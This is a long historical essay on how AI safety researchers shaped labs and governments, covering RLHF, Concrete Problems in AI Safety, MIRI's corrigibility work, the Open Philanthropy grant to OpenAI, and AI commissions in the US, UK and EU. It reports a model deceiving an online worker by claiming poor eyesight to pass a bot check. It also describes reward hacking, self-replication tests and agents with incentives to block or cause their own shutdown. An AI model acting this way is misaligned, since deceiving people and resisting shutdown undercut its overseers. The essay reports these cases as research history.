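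People at OpenAI wanted this technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for different reasons. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to get the simple version working so that researchers could move on to its deeper flaws, such as what to do when people can't tell whether an answer is good. Those building products wanted a model customers would find useful. Because RLHF served both purposes, companies adopted it quickly, but their adoption is weak evidence of how much they cared about advanced AI risk. RLHF also doesn't solve the harder problem Christiano wanted to reach, since a model can earn approval with a wrong answer that looks right.

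### Concrete problems

A year before the preference paper, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which a cleaning robot could go wrong:

- negative side effects: it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route;
- reward hacking: it covers a mess so that it can no longer see it;
- scalable oversight: it can't keep asking people what counts as rubbish, and throws away somebody's phone;
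- unsafe exploration: it experiments with a wet mop and an electrical socket;
- distributional shift: it learns to clean an office and then uses the same habits in a factory.

An obvious way to limit side effects is to penalise the robot for any change to the room, but this also gives it a reason to stop other people from changing things. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, though "doing nothing" is hardly safe for a robot carrying a heavy box. They could also penalise the robot for having influence, as measured by information theory. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of influence, because the robot can either press it or not.

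Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, supported the work and employed three of the six authors. A grant from FLI supported Christiano. The authors thanked Karnofsky, Dewey and a researcher at MIRI for helpful discussions. But they wrote for mainstream machine-learning researchers, and said that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. This was very close to what Karnofsky had hoped for in 2016.

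The paper succeeded at least in building up the research field. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a "landmark paper" and describes later work on its problems, including a set of simple simulated worlds in which researchers can test whether a system avoids irreversible changes. "Reward hacking" is now a standard term in the safety reports that companies publish with new models. It's harder to say whether the paper made any product safer. A system that cheats on its reward is often useless as well as unsafe, so companies would have had to deal with the problem anyway.

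### MIRI's idealised agents

Before anyone built a powerful agent, MIRI's researchers wanted to know how an ideally rational one should reason. Private donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, paid for much of this work, and FLI and Open Philanthropy contributed later.

One strand concerned "corrigibility", which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2015 Nate Soares and three co-authors considered an agent that pursues its normal goal until somebody presses its off switch, and then tries to shut down. If shutting down scores higher than normal work, the agent has a reason to get people to press the switch, and if it scores lower, a reason to stop them. Designers can balance the two scores exactly, but then the agent has no reason to keep the switch working. Soares and his co-authors did not find a full solution.

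MIRI's most admired result, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has worked out yet. If you haven't calculated the millionth digit of pi, it seems sensible to give each digit a 10% chance. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Garrabrant's team treated each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The prices had to prevent any trader with a reasonably fast strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The team proved that a computer could set such prices, but their program is far too slow to use.

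Outside experts were divided on the value of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI only $500,000 in 2016 because its advisers had doubts. It changed its mind partly because a respected machine-learning researcher praised the paper on logical uncertainty, and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced $3.75 million over three years.

The laboratories mostly did not take up this work. Amodei and his co-authors described it as more philosophical than their own and noted that it had not focused much on modern machine learning. The mathematics assumes an agent with an explicit goal, whereas engineers train a neural network by adjusting a vast number of internal values, none of which specifies what the network will pursue. Yudkowsky defended the work as an attempt to clear up basic confusions, comparing it to the Newtonian physics that engineers needed before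 they could plan a flight to the moon. MIRI later moved away from this programme, but safety researchers still use its vocabulary, including "corrigibility" and "alignment".

### Staff who moved

Christiano took his ideas to OpenAI himself. He joined after finishing his doctorate in 2017 and later ran its language model alignment team, while holding a research post at FHI, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast. He left in 2021 and founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). Jan Leike, his co-author from DeepMind, took over the team at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2024. Victoria Krakovna, who had helped found FLI, went to DeepMind.

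Anthropic drew more on this community than any other large AI company did. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Chris Olah and Tom Brown were among the OpenAI staff who left to start it in 2021, largely because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety. Between them they had worked on *Concrete Problems*, the preference paper and GPT-3. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, joined the staff in 2025.

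Governance researchers also moved to AI companies. Miles Brundage left FHI for OpenAI in 2018 and later led its policy research. Jade Leung went from GovAI to OpenAI, and Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, went to DeepMind, where he took charge of governance research. These jobs gave them access to decisions that outsiders only read about afterwards. But job titles are weak evidence of influence, since a company can hire experts and then ignore their advice.

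### Where the tests and frameworks came from

Companies now test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release, a practice the same people did much to establish. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI, led a team at ARC that examined early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in March 2023. Her team tested whether the models could gather money, copy themselves to other computers and keep themselves running without help, and found that they could not. In one trial, however, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight and persuaded an online worker to solve a test meant to screen out bots. Barnes's team later became METR, an independent organisation.

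*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and 20 co-authors published in May 2023, explained how companies should use such tests. The co-authors included Christiano, Dafoe, Leung and Shahar Avin of CSER. The paper recommended that companies test what harm a model could do and, separately, whether it was inclined to do it, and base decisions about training and release on the results.

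Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, with advice from Barnes's team. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the policy requires the company to have certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic borrowed the idea of numbered safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and DeepMind did so in May 2024.

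ARC was founded in 2021, so the institutions of the 2010s deserve only part of the credit. By late 2023, governments had also begun to press companies for such policies. But people from CSER, FHI and OpenAI's early safety team helped design the tests and argued for them when few others did. This is probably their clearest effect on what companies do.

### Did they speed up the race?

Some critics conclude from the same history that people who feared advanced AI helped companies build it sooner, starting with DeepMind. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Thiel, who was then MIRI's main donor and became DeepMind's first investor. Hassabis had prepared for a year and used chess to catch Thiel's interest at a party, according to Business Insider, citing a *New York Times* report. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million.

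Hagey (2025) suggests in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that the ties between Thiel, Yudkowsky and Sam Altman helped to shape OpenAI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He may have been teasing a critic, but he knew first-hand why OpenAI began. Safety-minded staff then did much of the work that made OpenAI successful. Dario Amodei oversaw the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Christiano's team made RLHF practical. Some of these staff later left and founded Anthropic, another frontier AI company.

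Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, guessed in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that ChatGPT had done as much for AI progress as $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. As evidence, he cited the early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", which behaved so erratically that he thought it commercially unviable. He believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but this belief rested on an outsider's guess.

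Christiano replied that RLHF was inevitable. He said John Schulman, whose team he credited with building ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good, and he thought training on well-written dialogues would have worked nearly as well. He attributed ChatGPT's popularity more to its convenient interface and the public's ignorance of how much language models had already improved than to RLHF. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano thought this might bring advanced AI forward by a week or two. He also argued that holding RLHF back would only have delayed progress and led to a more abrupt jump later.

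All these figures are guesses, and Christiano was defending his own work. If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, developing it early did little harm, but it also did less for safety. Christiano accepts that most research just makes things happen sooner, but he thinks the extra time to study RLHF's flaws was worth more than the lost weeks.

The DeepMind introduction is harder to dismiss, because money for such a company was scarce in 2010. Tremendous' *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (2026) quotes Hassabis saying initial funding was "very hard" to find. Thiel liked the investment partly because it was so unfashionable, according to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a review of a recent book about Hassabis. By late 2012 he was unwilling to invest more because the field had become too expensive and mainstream. That suggests the introduction made a limited difference.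 Without Thiel, DeepMind might have started later or failed, but within about three years large companies were competing for deep learning researchers. In 2017, Google's own staff, who had no particular connection to the AI safety institutes, invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

### The $30 million grant

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is the best-documented case. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) says that OpenAI asked about money for safety research and the funder proposed a broader partnership in response. Open Philanthropy would pay $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky would join the board and help oversee safety and governance. The case for the grant depended on this partnership. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any organisation that worked only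 on reducing risk. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

The grant sped up AI only if OpenAI could not have replaced the money quickly, the shortage would have delayed important work, and rival laboratories were too far behind to do that work themselves. OpenAI has said that its non-profit received about $130 million in total donations, so Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter. OpenAI spent roughly $30 million in 2017, so the grant would cover about a year's work at that rate.

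Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, has argued that it made no such difference. Without it, he thinks, OpenAI would most likely have gone to investors sooner than 2019 or got more money from its original backers. He puts the chance that OpenAI would never have got going at "effectively 0%", though few critics claim that. By his account, Altman was happy for Open Philanthropy to join in but didn't think it mattered much if it declined.

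One critic who debated this with Moskovitz compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough that attracts serious investors. With $100 million, OpenAI would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one breakthrough, and with $130 million it would have a 73% chance. On those assumptions, the $30 million grant mattered quite a lot. But if OpenAI could have drawn on the full $1 billion its backers had pledged, the grant would have made almost no difference.

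Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and had seen it raise several rounds of money on the strength of small milestones and a good story. He thought OpenAI only needed to raise another $30 million, on whatever terms it could get, to survive without the grant, not make a breakthrough worth $1 billion.

The backers never came close to giving what they had pledged, and Musk left the board in February 2018, so Moskovitz was too confident that OpenAI could have fallen back on them. But OpenAI might have found money elsewhere, since its leaders were already discussing a for-profit arm in 2017 and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. If there was a 20% chance that OpenAI would have failed to replace the grant in time, and this would have delayed it by six months, then the grant's expected speed-up was 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months for OpenAI.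 It was less for the field as a whole, because other laboratories were working on similar systems. Letters from 2017 and 2018 showing which other donors and investors OpenAI had approached, and what they had offered, would do more to settle the matter than further argument about probabilities.

OpenAI may have gained more from Open Philanthropy's endorsement than from its money. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suggested that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting an endorsement as a safety project instead. That was harder to replace than the money, since no other funder had the same standing among people worried about AI. If the endorsement persuaded talented researchers to join OpenAI, the grant could have hastened AI even though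 the money was replaceable. Surveys or interviews with people who joined between 2017 and 2019 could test this, but nobody seems to have asked them.

Any assessment of the grant must weigh any such harm against whatever Karnofsky achieved on the board. Moskovitz says Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that legal constraints limit what anyone can disclose. Board minutes might show whether he changed a particular decision. Without them, outsiders can roughly estimate the grant's harm but have very little evidence of its benefit.

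## Task forces and commissions in the United States and Britain

Government commissions are easier to study than company boards because they publish numbered recommendations, and because laws and budgets are public. Analysts can trace a commission's influence by listing its recommendations, looking for each one in later laws, budgets and agency rules, and asking whether it would have appeared there without the commission.

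The last and hardest step is estimating how many laws passed because of the commission. Suppose a commission makes 20 recommendations and 12 become law. Legislators had already introduced bills for seven of the 12, each with a 60% chance of passing without the commission, and nobody else would have proposed the other five. The commission then deserves credit for 5 + 7 × 0.4 = 7.8 laws rather than 12. In practice nobody knows the 60%, but a bill's date and wording offer some evidence. The commission deserves less credit for a bill that came before its report than for one that copies its draft.

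Even a careful count of adopted recommendations can overstate a commission's influence. Its members can recommend what the government already plans to do, and a feasibility study counts as much as a billion-dollar programme.

### The White House report of October 2016

In May 2016 the Obama White House set up a subcommittee on AI with officials from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA and NASA. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who was then deputy chief technology officer, co-chaired it. The White House also held five public workshops and received 161 written comments. That October the National Science and Technology Council published the subcommittee's findings as *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which made 23 recommendations.

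The council heard from people who worried about advanced AI. Dario Amodei spoke at one of the workshops, and the council reprinted almost in full the five problems that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrates with a cleaning robot. It also cited FLI's Puerto Rico conference and a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which half the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040.

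But the council concluded that fears about machines far cleverer than people "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that artificial general intelligence, which it called General AI, was at least decades away, and that the right policies for the near future were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and to fund research on longer-term problems.

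The council's forecast was almost compatible with that of Karnofsky, who was more worried about AI. Its covering letter called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, and Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI in that period at no less than 10%. But he thought that chance justified a major commitment.

The claim that the policies would be the same either way was reasonable in 2016, when hardly anyone was proposing limits on AI development and Karnofsky himself feared premature regulation. Officials who learn to test self-driving cars also learn something about testing more capable systems. But the policies can differ. Somebody who expects AI to escape human control might want the government to inspect or delay the training of the largest models, and nobody would propose that to protect privacy. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduced the passage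 for readers who cared about this question.

Three of the 23 recommendations did follow from taking general AI seriously. The council wanted officials to watch for milestones that might show it was getting closer, at home and abroad, and wanted companies to tell the government when they expected to reach one. Researchers at the workshops suggested what to look for:

- one system that handles a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does;
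- one method that replaces several specialised ones;
- a system that transfers what it has learned, so that training in English-to-Spanish translation helps it to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

GPT-3 came close to the second and third of these milestones in 2020, because a single model could translate, write poetry and answer questions without separate training for each. The subcommittee does not seem to have reported this publicly or published an updated list of milestones.

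### What survived the change of president

Donald Trump took office three months after the council published its report. Terah Lyons, who had helped write it, said in Nextgov's *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About* (2017) that the Obama team had intended its follow-up report on jobs as a "layup" for the new administration. But by March 2017 Trump had not appointed a director of the White House science office or a chief technology officer, and Lyons could not tell whether the subject was a priority for him. The science office had no permanent director until January 2019.

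AI policy work resumed in May 2018, when the administration announced a Select Committee on AI at a White House summit, according to AIwire's *U.S. Forms AI Brain Trust* (2018). Trump launched an "American AI Initiative" in February 2019. Tech Policy Press' *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI* presents this as building on the Obama reports. O'Reilly's *The Great Deception of the 2016 RFI*, a chapter by a critic of the science office, complains that the office ignored its predecessors' work by calling Trump the first president to make AI a research priority. They could both be right, because an administration can continue a policy without crediting the people who started it. If so, a search for acknowledgements would miss the earlier reports' influence.

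The council published a companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. One paragraph of the plan discussed software that might eventually rewrite itself. It called for research on systems that check their own behaviour against their designers' goals, ways to confine a system during testing, methods for learning what users value, and values that a system can't alter when it modifies itself. The plan cited both *Concrete Problems* and the research agenda that accompanied FLI's open letter.

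The Trump administration's 2019 update repeated that paragraph word for word. It also kept all seven original strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships with universities and companies, according to EPIC's *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019). The Biden White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) went further and listed "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence among the long-term dangers, but it dropped the four research topics and called only for "additional research".

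An idea from the AI safety institutes stayed in federal research plans under three presidents. The institutes did influence the plans, although copying a paragraph takes little effort. The National Science Foundation opened a programme dedicated to safe learning systems only in 2023, and Open Philanthropy, a private donor, paid for part of it. This suggests that the 2016 plan had not moved much federal money towards AI safety.

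The council also recommended more money for basic AI research, but funding would probably have grown without its report. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the Trump White House later claimed an increase of over 40%. But the council already expected spending to reach $1.2 billion in 2016, before anybody could act on its advice, and both parties wanted to keep ahead of China.

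### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in a defence act that Trump signed on 13 August 2018. *Defense Authorization Act Creates New "Commission on AI"* (2018), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a mandate to review the whole field and report within six months. Congress later gave the commission more time. It published an interim report in November 2019 and a final report of more than 700 pages in March 2021, then disbanded that October.

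Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair. The commission's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* also lists Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as members. Horvitz had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference. Jason Matheny, another member, had worked at FHI before he founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. At least two members therefore knew the arguments about advanced AI risk well.

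These arguments had little effect on the commission's main message, which was that the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. The commissioners wrote at length about safety, but mostly about whether soldiers and officials could have "justified confidence" in the systems they used. Systems escaping human control altogether were not among their central concerns. They also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

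One of the commission's recommendations did bear directly on catastrophe. It called on the United States to affirm that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human "in the loop", and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commission probably had little effect on American policy, because the head of the Pentagon's own AI centre had already ruled out giving AI nuclear command and control in 2019. It has a better claim to have put the idea on the diplomatic agenda.

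### Which recommendations became law

Unlike most commissions, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence supplied draft legislation with its report and stayed to lobby for it. Yll Bajraktari, its executive director, told Defense Daily that it would spend about six months working with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon, starting with the "low-hanging fruit". It concentrated on the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year, so many smaller measures are attached to it.

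Two members of the House, the Democrat Jim Langevin and the Republican Elise Stefanik, did much of the work of getting the commission's recommendations into defense legislation. According to MeriTalk's *Reps. Langevin, Stefanik Incorporating AI Recommendations, Growing Workforce in FY 2022 NDAA*, Stefanik said that many of the commission's earlier recommendations had entered the previous year's act. In 2021 a House committee adopted 11 more of the pair's amendments by voice vote, Langevin announced in *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a statement on Vote Smart. Amendments adopted in committee can still be removed before a bill becomes law.

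Langevin and Stefanik had also led the effort to create the commission, so it is harder to tell what the commission itself achieved. They might have wanted similar laws anyway, and the commission may mainly have given them detailed proposals backed by a respected name.

The largest claim about the commission's influence is wrong. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a newsletter item summarising a *Wired* article, states that "over 190 laws" included the commission's recommendations in 2021 alone. Congress passed only about 80 laws that year. The figure may count bills, or separate clauses of bills, many of which never became law.

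Tracing one recommendation from proposal to outcome is a better test of the commission's influence. In 2020 the commission proposed a National AI Research Resource to give academics the computing power and data that only large companies could afford. The defence act for 2021 created a task force to plan it. The task force published its plan in January 2023, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot a year later. The commission clearly helped, probably by making the plan more likely or bringing it forward. But it probably does not deserve all the credit, because Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI was campaigning for much the same thing with other universities' support.

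Other AI measures required little. According to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*, one on shared military data gave the Pentagon 270 days to tell Congress whether to create a pilot programme. Another section of the same act, listed in the legal database AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*, required the Pentagon to report what it was doing about the commission's recommendations and how much it was spending on each.

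The commission's expensive proposals were the least successful. It wanted federal spending on non-military AI research to double every year to reach $32 billion in 2026, and Congress never came close. Its advice on restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment fared better, since the government imposed sweeping export controls in 2022.

Defence acts have since begun to deal with more advanced systems. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for 2026. One of them creates a committee of senior Pentagon officials to set policy on future AI, including artificial general intelligence. The commission deserves little credit for that committee, because it had closed four years earlier and the technology had changed enormously since then. The commission may, however, have helped establish the habit of putting AI policy into the defence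 act.

### Industry ties and secrecy

Critics objected that the commissioners stood to gain from their own advice. Four of them worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and in December 2022 the Pentagon chose those four companies to share cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI companies while he was chair without publicly disclosing the investments, though it found no sign that he had broken any rule.

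The commissioners' ties to AI companies may reflect industry capture or a need for expertise, since the people who knew most about large AI systems worked for companies that sold them. The commission's call for more military AI suited those companies, but many defence officials with no shares in them wanted the same. The Pentagon awarded the cloud contracts through a separate process. A fairer test of capture would be whether the commissioners recommended anything that would cost their employers a lot of money, and few of their proposals for subsidies, purchases and training schemes would have done so.

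The commission held its early meetings in private, and EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, sued it over its secrecy in September 2019. A federal judge ruled that December that the commission had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2020 he ruled that it also had to open its meetings to the public, and it did so. By then it had been working for more than a year, and outsiders had missed the period when it chose its priorities.

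### New York City's task force

New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force was an AI ethics body and did not work on advanced AI. This section includes it because its failure was unusually visible and had causes that could affect any advisory group.

In 2017 James Vacca, a New York City councilman, introduced a bill on the software that city agencies used to allocate services, impose penalties and direct the police. It would have required agencies to publish the source code and let people test the systems with their own data. After city officials and companies objected, the council settled for a task force that would recommend procedures. The mayor, Bill de Blasio, named its members in May 2018. City officials led the task force, which also included academics and campaigners.

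The law gave the task force no power to make agencies hand over information. In April 2019 two academic members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, told the council that the city, citing privacy and security, had still not given them details of any system it used. City officials thought the task force could write general procedures without examining particular systems, but many outside members found this absurd. It is hard to write rules for explaining a decision to the person affected without knowing how any of the decisions are made.

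The members also disagreed about what counted as an "automated decision system". Officials feared that a broad definition would cover ordinary spreadsheets, while campaigners feared that a narrow one would let agencies exempt any system they did not want to discuss.

The task force published its report in November 2019, with general advice about building expertise, informing the public and making somebody in city government responsible for these systems. AI Now, whose co-founder Meredith Whittaker had sat on the task force, replied two weeks later with *Confronting Black Boxes*, a "shadow report" edited by its policy director, Rashida Richardson. The shadow report criticised how the city had run the process and made the concrete proposals campaigners had wanted, such as public disclosure of the systems and assessments of their effects.

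De Blasio created a post of algorithms officer on the day of the task force's report, as it had recommended. This is weak evidence of the task force's influence, because his own officials had led it. His successor, Eric Adams, moved the work into a new technology office in 2022. A separate law now requires agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use, which is closer to what the outside members had asked for.

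The national commission had allies in Congress and access to classified briefings, while the New York task force had no powerful sponsor or inside information. An outside panel on advanced AI would be in a similar position to the task force if a company refused to let it examine unreleased models.

### Three bodies in Britain

The House of Lords appointed a committee on AI in June 2017, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones. Its report, *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?*, followed in April 2018 and made 74 recommendations. The committee had discussed machines far more intelligent than people, but thought the real risks and opportunities were much more mundane, though still pressing. It advised against a general AI law at that stage and proposed five principles for a voluntary code. One was that nobody should give AI autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

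Ministers replied in June and agreed with much of the report, often by pointing to work already in progress. Ten days after the report came out, they had published a deal with the AI industry worth nearly £1 billion. Such a deal takes longer than ten days to negotiate, so the committee can't have caused it. The government's refusals are better evidence of how much influence the committee had. The peers wanted the Ministry of Defence to change its definition of an autonomous weapon, which required such sophisticated understanding that hardly any real weapon would qualify, but the ministry declined. The committee ended with its report, as such committees do, although another Lords committee checked on progress in 2020 and warned against complacency.

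The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation dates from the November 2017 budget. Its creation is evidence that the government acted on the AI community's proposals, since Belfield reports that the community had proposed the centre and campaigned for it. The Royal Society and the British Academy had also called for a body to oversee the use of data. Ministers never kept their promise to give the centre a basis in law, which would have made it harder to ignore or abolish.

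The centre worked on problems such as targeted advertising and biased algorithms. Its clearest success came from a review of bias, published in November 2020, which recommended that public bodies be required to explain publicly how they used algorithms in important decisions about people. A year later the government issued a standard form for these explanations. Its use was voluntary until February 2024, when ministers made it compulsory for central departments as a matter of policy rather than law. Departments were slow to comply. The centre can reasonably claim credit for the requirement, because it proposed it early and then helped design the form.

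Ministers let the centre's independent board lapse in September 2023, and in February 2024 they renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Its staff, who were officials in the science ministry, could still give advice, but the unit no longer had an independent board that could disagree with ministers in public.

The AI Council came from a 2017 review for the government by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti. Its members, drawn from business, universities and public bodies, started work in 2019 under the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub. In January 2021 they published a roadmap of 16 recommendations, chiefly about research, skills, data and public trust. They asked for a national AI strategy, and the government produced one that September. Britain might well have written one anyway, since Belfield had counted more than 30 national and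 international AI strategies by 2020.

The British government said in its strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, a remarkable statement for its time. The statement probably did not come from the council, whose roadmap had concentrated on other things. The Oxford and Cambridge centres are a plausible source, since officials knew them, but only the drafts and correspondence could confirm this. The strategy included no large programme to address that risk. When ministers put serious money into advanced AI in 2023, they set up a new taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute, and closed the council.

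### The bodies compared

None of these bodies could compel anyone to follow its advice, so the second column gives whatever other powers or advantages it had.

| Body | Powers | Treatment of advanced AI risk | Recommendations adopted | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House subcommittee, 2016 report | Membership from across government | A reason for monitoring and research, but not for new policy | Research plan kept and revised; no public list of milestones | Plan updated in 2019 and 2023 |
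| National Security Commission on AI | Classified briefings; draft laws; sponsors in Congress | Marginal, apart from human control of nuclear weapons | Many in defence acts, often as studies; largest spending plans ignored | Ended in October 2021 |
| New York task force | No right to information | None | An algorithms officer, later absorbed | Ended in 2019 |
| House of Lords committee | Could call witnesses; government had to reply | Discussed, then set aside | Several, mostly already in progress | Ended in 2018 |
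| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | No basis in law | Little | Transparency standard for public bodies | A unit in the science ministry since 2024 |
| AI Council | Regular access to ministers and officials | Little | National AI strategy | Closed in 2023 |

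## Expert groups in the European Union, the OECD, the United Nations and China

The European Union passed a general law on AI in 2024, which neither the United States nor Britain has done. Much of what the law requires of companies first appeared in voluntary ethics guidelines that 52 outside experts wrote for the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws. The Commission appointed these experts, the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), in June 2018. It asked them for a report on ethics within nine months and another on policy and investment.

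Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from firms such as Nokia, Google and IBM and three from trade associations, which together made up half the group. They found only four experts in ethics. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, replies that companies belonged in the group because they would have to put the guidelines into practice. She coordinated the group for the Commission, so she knew its work well but also had reason to defend it.

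People who worried about advanced AI also had some access to the group. Jaan Tallinn was a member, and Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin advised it, according to CSER's *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019).

### How the guidelines changed

The AI HLEG published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. The draft had five principles and ten requirements, while the final version of April 2019 had four principles and seven requirements. The group dropped the principle of beneficence, or doing good. It reduced the ten requirements to six, mostly by merging related ones, such as robustness with safety and privacy with data governance, and then added a seventh on the well-being of society and the environment.

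Some commenters complained that the draft mixed up ethics and law, which might let companies treat good intentions as a substitute for obeying rules. The group set up a small team of lawyers to review the text, and the final version lists "lawful" separately from "ethical" and "robust". It also states that the guidelines are not meant to replace or deter regulation.

The last chapter was a checklist for developers. The members doubted it was ready, so they persuaded the Commission to let organisations try it first. The trial ended in December 2019, and the group presented the finished checklist in July 2020, according to the European Commission.

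### The lost red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, became the group's best-known internal critic. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online shop Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring of the kind China was reported to use, automatic facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

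By December the draft called these "critical concerns", and the members said openly that they disagreed about them. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Metzinger blamed the industry members. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC said the head of Digitaleurope, a trade association whose members include Google and Microsoft, had made sure the term was removed. The Digitaleurope head declined to comment.

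Metzinger called this "ethics washing" in a newspaper article that April. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces part of it, including his complaint that the guidelines were "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had helped Metzinger draft passages that the group left out, agreed with him in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

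The change was smaller than "no red lines" suggests. All four items above remained in the document as concerns. The group also wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that nobody should go ahead with a system "in that form" if it requires an unacceptable trade-off. Metzinger (2019) acknowledged this last point in slides he showed at the European Parliament. But the list did lose most of its practical force, because a developer can check a product against a ban on scoring citizens much more easily than against a general statement about dignity.

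Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissent, but none did. Metzinger signed too, and he thought the guidelines were still the best in the world on the subject.

### The paragraph on long-term risk

The draft had a short section on "potential longer-term concerns", including conscious machines and artificial general intelligence that repeatedly improves itself. A footnote described, in terms close to MIRI's, the worry that even if designers carefully gave a self-improving system human values, nothing would guarantee that each new version kept them. According to the section, such scenarios might be very unlikely, but the harm could be great enough to justify spending money on understanding them better.

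This caused more argument than anything else in the guidelines. According to Smuha, the members were still debating it in the last hour of their last meeting. Klöver and Fanta report that the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed.

The final guidelines still have a paragraph on longer-term concerns, which recommends assessing them regularly, so Klöver and Fanta's report that the section "disappeared completely", leaving only a footnote, is not quite right. The group moved the examples to a footnote and added that many people considered them unrealistic. It cut the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its values, and the call to spend money on the problem.

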